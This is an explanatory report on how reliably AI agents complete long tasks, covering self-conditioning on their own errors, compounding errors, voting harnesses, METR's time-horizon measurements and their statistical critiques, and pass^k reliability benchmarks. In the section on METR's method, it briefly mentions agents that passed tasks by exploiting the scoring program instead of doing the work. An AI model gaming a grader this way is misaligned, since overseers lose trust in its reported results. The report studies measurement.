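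The growing length of the conversation or the models' own earlier mistakes might have caused this drop in accuracy. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors.

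They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text. After a series of wrong answers, that may be another wrong answer. Larger models also showed the effect. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate when it contained errors.

Similar behaviour may occur in real agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They warn that these judgements are subjective. An agent that repeats a useless search may be copying its own mistake, or it may have nothing better to try.

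Reasoning models did much better. Qwen3 models with reasoning on were equally accurate on turn 100 whether the history was correct or entirely wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to seek the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. The setup also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their old answers. Ignoring earlier turns works in this task, but an agent that has renamed its own account has to deal with that change in later steps.

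The evidence on a newer model, GPT-5.2, is mixed. Pushkin and Abbé (*LEAD*, 2026) asked it, at a low reasoning setting, to predict eight moves of a board puzzle at a time. When the first move was right, the later ones were usually right too, which they interpret as a helpful form of self-conditioning. But unlike Sinha and colleagues, they did not plant errors, so a correct first move may just mean that the starting position was easy. GPT-5.2 may still depend on its own earlier steps within a single answer, but the experiment doesn't show that past mistakes cause new ones.

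### Do late steps go wrong more often?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) measured how success changes with the number of steps. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models, from a Llama model with about a billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. Most of the models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old by then, so the results are weak evidence about the leading agents of 2026.

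The models worked on four kinds of artificial task, and a program checked every answer. Three were keeping several account balances up to date, following a variable through a series of assignments, and applying a sequence of edits to a short text. In the fourth, which was closest to an agent's normal work, the model had to follow a hidden chain of links and could see the next link only by calling a tool.

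The *p*ⁿ curve fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. On the hidden chain, for example, Qwen2.5-72B completed every run with two or four links, 87% with eight and 13% with sixteen. Under a constant error rate, doubling the length squares the success rate, so the model should have completed about 76% of the sixteen-link runs. The percentages in this test are all close to multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs at each length. The figures are therefore rough, but chance would not easily explain so large a gap.

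Mittal also found that within long runs, mean per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered. In 21% of runs, the model wrote at least one reply that the software could not read as a valid action.

Mittal interprets the fall as a rising hazard rate, but there are at least two other possible explanations. One is that earlier errors carried over into later balances. Mittal does not define per-step accuracy. If it is measured by comparing each balance with the true balance, a single early slip will make the later balances wrong even if the agent does every later sum correctly. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by checking whether each addition is correct given the model's previous total.

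The other explanation is that late steps were harder, since the agent had to find what it needed in a longer history. Comparing early steps with late ones cannot show whether the steps got harder or the agent got worse, because the steps themselves are different.

Zhao avoids the problem by putting the same steps into tasks of different lengths. The model received a starting number and two lists, and had to multiply and add repeatedly, using each result in the next step. The 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The gap was twice as large for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which Zhao tested with 48 and 96 steps.

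Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, though they added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half. These are arithmetic exercises, and nobody has shown that the same happens in office tasks. Still, they show that *p* is not fixed for a given model, because the same step can become harder just by being part of a longer task.

Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24. Its error rate fell back to that of a short task. A harness could do the same by restarting the model at intervals, but it would need a way to confirm that each intermediate result was correct.

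Cutting the history may not help. In Mittal's study, success fell faster when the harness passed on a shortened history. Mittal suggests that this history left out earlier reasoning that the agents still needed. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite when they kept only the most recent turns, but in their task those turns contained the running total, which was all the model needed to continue.

Mittal's forecasts for longer jobs are less useful. From a mean per-step reliability of 0.61, Mittal projects 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100. But a single agent with that reliability at every step would succeed about 2% of the time over 8 steps (0.61⁸) and almost never over 100. An average over several models and tasks could decline as slowly as Mittal projects if some of them were nearly perfect.

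### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a harness can keep errors from compounding. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model that made one error in every thousand moves would have practically no chance of finishing.

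The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is small and fairly cheap. The harness made separate calls for each move, and each call contained only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position. Because no call included a long history, the model's mistakes did not accumulate in its context.

For each move, the harness collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded replies that were in the wrong format or reached 750 tokens, because such replies often came from confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

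Voting works because the same wrong answer rarely wins by chance. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong replies are the same, the right answer wins by a margin of *k* votes with probability *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). With 99.9% accuracy and a margin of three, the vote is wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical for very long tasks.

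This only works if the steps are small. If each call had to produce many moves, replies would rarely match in full, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call. The harness must also compare replies, which is easy when it can look for exact matches, and the next call needs a short, complete description of the situation. The Towers of Hanoi meets all these conditions, and the researchers supplied the strategy themselves. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a model could carry out instructions for a very long time.

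Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step. When GPT-4.1 mini was given the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times, so its errors were close to random. Even so, one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a three-vote margin reduces its success rate to 23%, and requiring a ten-vote margin reduces it to 2%.

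Pushkin and Abbé found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places on a row of squares. Using voting and a separate call for each move, GPT-5.2 always solved the version with 14 pieces on each side, which takes 224 moves. It never solved the 15-piece version, which takes 255, but it solved the 16-piece version, which takes 288, in 96% of attempts. Length therefore can't explain the 15-piece failures. In that version, the model was wrong more than half the time on a few moves, so the wrong move still won when more votes were added.

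They fixed this by giving the model a little more context. When the votes on a move disagreed, the harness prompted the model for predictions eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and the one before it, and combined the answers. GPT-5.2 then solved the 15-piece version every time. Breaking a task into single steps protects the model from earlier errors, but it can also remove information that would help the model detect new ones.

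An office job is much harder to divide this way. In the Alex Turner task, the information was spread across a chat service, a staff directory and a wiki, and nobody supplied a list of steps. If the model consistently picked the wrong colleague to ask, taking a vote among its answers would not correct the mistake.

### What compounding leaves unexplained

Compounding errors help explain why the agents that companies praised in 2025 mostly did short jobs. Capital One's agent, for example, can answer a shopper's question or book a test drive in a few steps, so an error rate that would ruin a hundred-step task does limited damage.

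The formula is less helpful for failures that happen every time. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, all of an agent's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Many failures therefore seem to depend on the particular task, as with the 15-piece puzzle, rather than on random slips. To understand them, researchers need to know which step the agent cannot do and why, but the formula treats all steps alike.

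The formula also takes the rates of error and repair as given, so it cannot explain why they were good enough for much of coding by the end of 2025 but not for ordering groceries without help. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on long tasks.

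## How long a task can an agent finish, and how sure is the measurement?

Without such a theory, researchers have to measure how long a task an agent can finish. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in March 2025. It measures every agent in human working time, so models from different years can be compared.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

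METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person between about a second and 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions, for example to write a certain function or train a classifier, and a program that marks the result pass or fail.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled people to do it and timing them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. According to a blog review of METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two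 hours, while an ordinary average would be two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no usable human time. METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

The agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, within a limit on time and tokens. METR's staff check for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them.

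The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results. METR assumes that the agent completes a task of length *t* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

and looks for the values of *h* and β that best match the passes and fails. Very similar tasks count for less, so that a large family of them does not dominate the result. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, the curve has the S shape that statisticians call logistic.

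Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which imply a β of about 0.6. The same formula gives a 90% horizon of about 18 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, but the 99% figure is not trustworthy, for reasons explained below.

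### Why the 80% horizon is so short

If Opus 4.6 had a constant hazard rate, its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, or 3 hours 51 minutes. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon is less than a third of that. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a year earlier, the two figures were nearly the same.

METR's curve has an extra parameter, β, and the best fit for Opus 4.6 was a shallow curve. It predicts 80% success on tasks of 1 hour 10 minutes and 40% on 24-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard rate would predict 93% and 25%.

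Part of the reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as in the example of database and web design tasks. Zhao gives a test of whether such a mixture could explain a curve. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with either a constant or a rising hazard rate within each task. Opus 4.6 meets this condition, since its 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

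The other part comes from the way METR fits the curve. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on those tasks count heavily against it, and the fitted curve ends up shallower. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the agent's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. With a 50% horizon of 9 hours, a constant hazard rate would predict an 80% horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, so most of the gap disappears. Much of the gap therefore depends on how the agent did on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

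### The measurements from March 2025 to November 2026

The first paper's headline figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 50 minutes, although the fitted curve gives 59. The table shows how the leading results grew after that. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from METR's report on GPT-5, as quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Published | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
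| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | – |
| February 2026, corrected in March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new tasks | up to 27 h | – |

METR's estimate of the horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months apart. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and from about 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. These intervals overlap too much to establish how large the increase was.

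The intervals were wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Its first set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 of that length. This was still too few by 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

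Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That doesn't include the cost of writing the tasks.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also covers open-ended tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on those.

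The first paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months, based on models released from 2019 to early 2025. At that pace, a task length of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. It actually grew from about 1 hour to 27, which means it doubled every 4.2 months on average. The old and new figures come from different tasks, so this is only a rough check on METR's figure of 3.6 months, but both rates are much faster than the original trend.

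### What a time horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR explains that successful agents are faster than people largely because they need fewer actions, since they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

It also doesn't mean the agent can replace 12 hours of an experienced employee's work. METR times people who are new to each task and have only the written instructions. An engineer who already knows the code would need less time, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which tend to involve other people and results that no program can score.

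METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its multi-hour tasks are more like repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

#### Half of what?

METR says a 50% horizon means something between always completing half of the tasks of that length and having an even chance on each one. It looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed about a third of these tasks on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

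On two-thirds of the tasks, the six attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If each attempt had been a coin toss, that would have happened on only about 3% of tasks. A company that gives GPT-5 the same few jobs every day may therefore find it dependable on some and useless on others, and trying again would help with only about a third of them. The company would still have to find out which jobs are which, because the time horizon doesn't show that.

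#### Other kinds of work

In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the first paper, published *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a list of common misreadings. One is that a time horizon applies to every kind of work. When METR repeated the method with tasks from other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model looks at a screen and clicks, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at seeing what was on the screen. METR found exponential growth in other fields too, but from very different starting points.

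That difference helps explain the disappointing products of 2025. In June 2025, Operator ran on o3, whose software horizon was 92 minutes. Dividing that by the ratio of 40 to 100 gives about one to two minutes for visual computer use. Timothy B. Lee could fill his grocery cart by hand in under four minutes, so the job was probably too long for Operator to do reliably. The estimate is rough because the ratio was not measured on Operator or on grocery sites, but it shows how a model could do an hour of programming and still struggle to fill a grocery cart.

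In some fields, a time horizon may have no clear meaning. The method works only if agents do worse on tasks that take people longer. On a test of understanding videos, METR found only a weak relationship between how long tasks take people and how well agents do. Higher-priced freelance programming jobs should usually take longer, but OpenAI found that price did not predict whether models could do them, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

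#### Higher success rates

Many jobs need a success rate far above 50%. Kwa thinks some are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly or hard to detect. He also warns that doubling an agent's horizon may not halve the supervision it needs. An agent that needs help half as often may get stuck in more complicated ways, so each problem may take longer to fix.

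A 99% horizon would be more useful to such a buyer, but METR cannot measure one with its current tasks. Kwa estimates that it would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR has across all lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken or had the wrong answer recorded, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

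The 80% horizon is also a weaker measure than it looks. METR's curve has only two parameters, so results at one end of the range of task lengths affect the fit at the other. An agent that gets better at very long tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon, just as Opus 4.6 would have had a shorter 50% horizon if it had passed every easy task.

### How much the figures depend on the curve and the clock

Barry's March 2026 note, prompted by an error in METR's curve fitting, is METR's own attempt to find out how much its choices affect its measurements. Until 3 March, the fitting procedure included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

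He concentrated on Opus 4.6, then the best model, because few tasks were hard enough to estimate the long end of its curve precisely. He tried other curves and fitting methods. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A simpler version of METR's curve, with the same slope for every model, best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

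The measured and estimated task lengths are another source of error. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors inflate the 50% horizon of the best models. Some tasks are classed as long only because someone's time or guess was too high, and an agent that passes one gets credit for a longer task than it has done.

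Nobody can remove this noise from the data, so Barry added random errors of increasing size to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizons with no errors. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6, along with the results when he kept only the tasks METR has never published.

| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
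| As published | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Adjusted for noise | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The figure in the last row is less than half the published 50% horizon, though still just inside the confidence interval. Barry warns against relying on the noise-adjusted figures, because the method extends a trend into a region with no data. When he instead capped every task at eight hours, recent horizons fell by only 10 to 15%. The 80% horizon changes far less than the 50% horizon in these tests, so for Opus 4.6 "about an hour at 80%" is safer to quote than "12 hours at 50%".

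Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. It often accounts for a factor of two in either direction, and METR's confidence intervals already allow for it.

Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption, that making a task ten times as long makes it harder by the same amount everywhere on the scale. They estimate the relationship from the results of 26 models instead. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily with length elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method mostly changes the figures for GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, their curves nearly match METR's. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but point out that difficulty could level off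 again or rise steeply for tasks longer than the current ones.

### Are the 80% horizons ten times too high?

The harshest statistical criticism came from Jonas Moss in February 2026. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, he reanalysed METR's data with a Bayesian version of the statistical models that examiners use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. His version assigns each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty that depends partly on the task's length and partly on chance.

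His argument distinguishes two meanings of "80% success on one-hour tasks": success on a typical task and average success across all tasks. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of one-hour task, and an agent completes 99%, 90% and 30% of them. It passes the 80% mark on the middle kind, but it succeeds on only 73% of tasks picked at random because the hard kind lowers the average so much. The average is the more relevant figure for a buyer who doesn't know which kind of task will come up.

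For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones. METR's figure was 15 minutes. He concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too high.

Kwa and Barry replied in the comments that METR's result should already be close to the average over random tasks, because METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones. Moss conceded that he had wrongly described METR's method as measuring typical tasks, but he did not accept that it measures random ones. Barry had built his own Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons for the latest models were about twice as high as METR's, not ten times lower. He suspected that Moss's model treats errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. As he recalled, only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured rather than estimated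 human times.

Barry's later note includes a more direct check, a method that assumes no particular curve and uses only success rates among tasks of similar length, both easy and hard. For Opus 4.6, it gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 7 minutes before any noise adjustment, almost the same as METR's. If a random task of that length were much harder than METR's curve implies, this method should have shown it. A tenfold error therefore looks unlikely for METR's own tasks, though a twofold error in either direction is plausible.

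Moss also argued that one cannot tell the shape of the growth from the data. Steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. With steady exponential growth, horizons would reach one month in September 2028 and 125 years in July 2032. With accelerating growth, they would reach those lengths in November 2027 and December 2029. Kwa objected that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, which the more exotic curves would probably fit poorly. When Moss added the older results, the fits still differed little.

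### Do laboratories train on similar tasks?

In December 2025 the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot*, by the user shash42, pointed out that almost all of that year's progress was in the range of one to four hours, where METR's first set had only 14 tasks. Descriptions of the tasks were public, and most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A company could buy or generate similar exercises, train on them and greatly increase its horizon by passing one or two more tasks. The post argues that companies have their own reasons to train on such work, so the chart measures what they are already concentrating on. It doesn't accuse them of trying to raise their METR scores.

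The small number of tasks can also lower a model's measured horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours. According to the post, only six tasks were in that range, most of them cybersecurity contests, and Anthropic may have avoided training the model in a skill that attackers could use.

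METR's defenders had a good answer to the post's claim that the logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replaced the curve with a crude straight line and still found the trend. The defenders said less about training. In Barry's comparison of published and unpublished tasks, leaving out the published tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10% for most models, so companies have probably not trained on the published tasks themselves. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon drops by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks that it passed far more often than Opus 4.5 had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

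None of this rules out training on similar tasks, and Kwa doesn't deny the problem. Any task that a program can score can also be used for training, and companies train heavily on such tasks. Kwa writes that to avoid overestimating what agents can do in practice, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, "which is hard". Results from other fields may not settle the matter either. A critic writing at Transformer, an AI newsletter, argues that companies also train for the benchmarks behind those results, and that many of the benchmarks' task lengths are guesses.

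Evidence from inside the companies is consistent with this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of agents. The trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. This was 133 times the central estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

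The choice of curve can't explain a gap this large, and METR's measurements explain only part of it. Forecasters derived the 26.7 hours from the models' scores on an index of other benchmarks; METR didn't measure it. METR's best figure in November was 27 hours at 50% success, and its 80% horizons have been several times shorter than its 50% ones. The extrapolation was probably already well above METR's results before anyone compared it with office work. Still, even an 80% horizon of an hour or two would be many times longer than what Naam found at the two companies.

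### Which results survive the criticism

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) carried the uncertainty in the times humans took on the tasks through the whole calculation, which made the confidence intervals 14% wider. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a person giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

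If the people METR timed all took twice as long as they should have, every task length and every horizon would be double its true value. The ratio between one model's horizon and the next would stay the same, and so would the doubling time. Only an error that is proportionally larger or smaller on longer tasks can change the doubling time.

METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham has a related worry about the longest tasks, most of which have no measured human time. A consistent mistake in the estimates could make progress in 2025 seem to speed up more or less than it did. Recent doubling times depend on those tasks more than earlier doubling times did.

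Kwa himself defends the trend but not the individual figures. He writes that he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. Errors of this size are far too small to explain an increase from two seconds for GPT-2 to many hours in 2026.

### How the forecasts turned out

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (2025) in August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.) He had previously seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt estimated that horizons had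 doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps.

If horizons had doubled every 135 days, they would have reached eight hours in April 2026. Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February according to METR's published figure, but not after Barry's adjustment for noise. The fast progress Greenblatt had considered came about half a year late.

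Ajeya Cotra's forecast was wrong in the other direction. On 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, she predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up.

Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, did not take Opus 4.6's 12 hours literally, but the individual results impressed her. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. Working from very precise specifications, agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.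 She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure it.

Cotra also doubted that the measure would make sense at that length. A one-hour debugging job is hard to share, because each action depends on the one before. A month of software work usually divides into parts that several people can do at once, and a year's work nearly always does. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, they might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. She expected this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

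METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to Cotra's January median and far below her March guess. It isn't a fair test of the March guess, because METR used harder tasks than those in its old set, which were the kind Cotra's guess was about. But it is the only published measurement, and it falls well inside the range Cotra had abandoned as too cautious.

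## Do agents become reliable as fast as they become capable?

An agent fails about half the time on tasks the length of its 50% time horizon, and its 80% horizon is usually much shorter. Anyone who wants an agent to do a job unsupervised also needs to know whether it will succeed every time.

### What an average success rate hides

Researchers use three measures with confusingly similar names:

- **pass@1** is the chance that an agent succeeds in a single attempt, averaged over all tasks.
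- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has the same average success rate as one that always solves the same nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. But their results over eight attempts at each task are very different.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
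|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Always solves nine in ten, never the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

These two agents are the extremes. Any agent that averages 90% has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%. A pass^8 near 90% means the agent fails on the same tasks each time, like the booking agent that failed only on trips with stopovers.

The right measure depends on the job. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent eight times and keep whichever program passes, so the measure that matters is pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. In customer service, each attempt affects a real customer, so pass^8, the chance that all eight succeed, is more informative.

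To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate what share of the possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 70 groups of four contain only successes, which gives a pass^4 of 21%. Simply raising the success rate to the power of *k* overestimates pass^k on average when there are few runs. In this example, it would give 32% (75% to the fourth power).

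### Eight attempts at the same customer request

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for agents that serve customers of an online shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has company rules to follow and tools for reading and changing a database. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money. A program checks whether the final database matches the single correct outcome and whether the agent told her the right amounts of money.

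GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8, the share of tasks it would complete in all of eight attempts, was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o therefore handled some requests dependably and others erratically.

An audit cited by Rabanser and colleagues also found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the scoring key. Even a perfect agent would fail some of those tasks every time.

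Later versions of τ-bench cover more kinds of work. τ²-bench adds 114 telephone-support tasks in which the customer, as well as the agent, can use tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). τ-trait adds remote healthcare and customers with more varied behaviour. *CAST* (2026) uses pass^k to score agents on τ-trait.

### Reliability and accuracy from 2024 to 2026

To find out whether newer agents are more reliable, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests used the 26 airline tasks without known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

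The researchers measured the four properties described earlier: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For consistency, they ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, the costs, and the kinds and order of the agent's actions. For robustness, they made tools fail, changed the format of data, or reworded requests with typos and abbreviations, then divided the agent's accuracy under these conditions by its normal accuracy.

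To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination is the chance that the agent gave a higher rating to a task it completed than to one it failed. Random ratings would score 0.5. To measure safety, they used GPT-4o to check the record of each run for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

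Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores of all 15 agents. The table compares the average scores of the five least accurate agents with those of the five most accurate.

| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 |
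| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability (without safety) | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Reliability improved less than accuracy. The better agents had closed about 66% of the gap between weak agents and a perfect score in accuracy, and 44% in reliability. This is a fairer comparison than the relative increases, which exaggerate the difference. Accuracy more than doubled while overall reliability rose by about a sixth, but weak agents had less room to improve on reliability. They already scored 0.73, partly because most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats.

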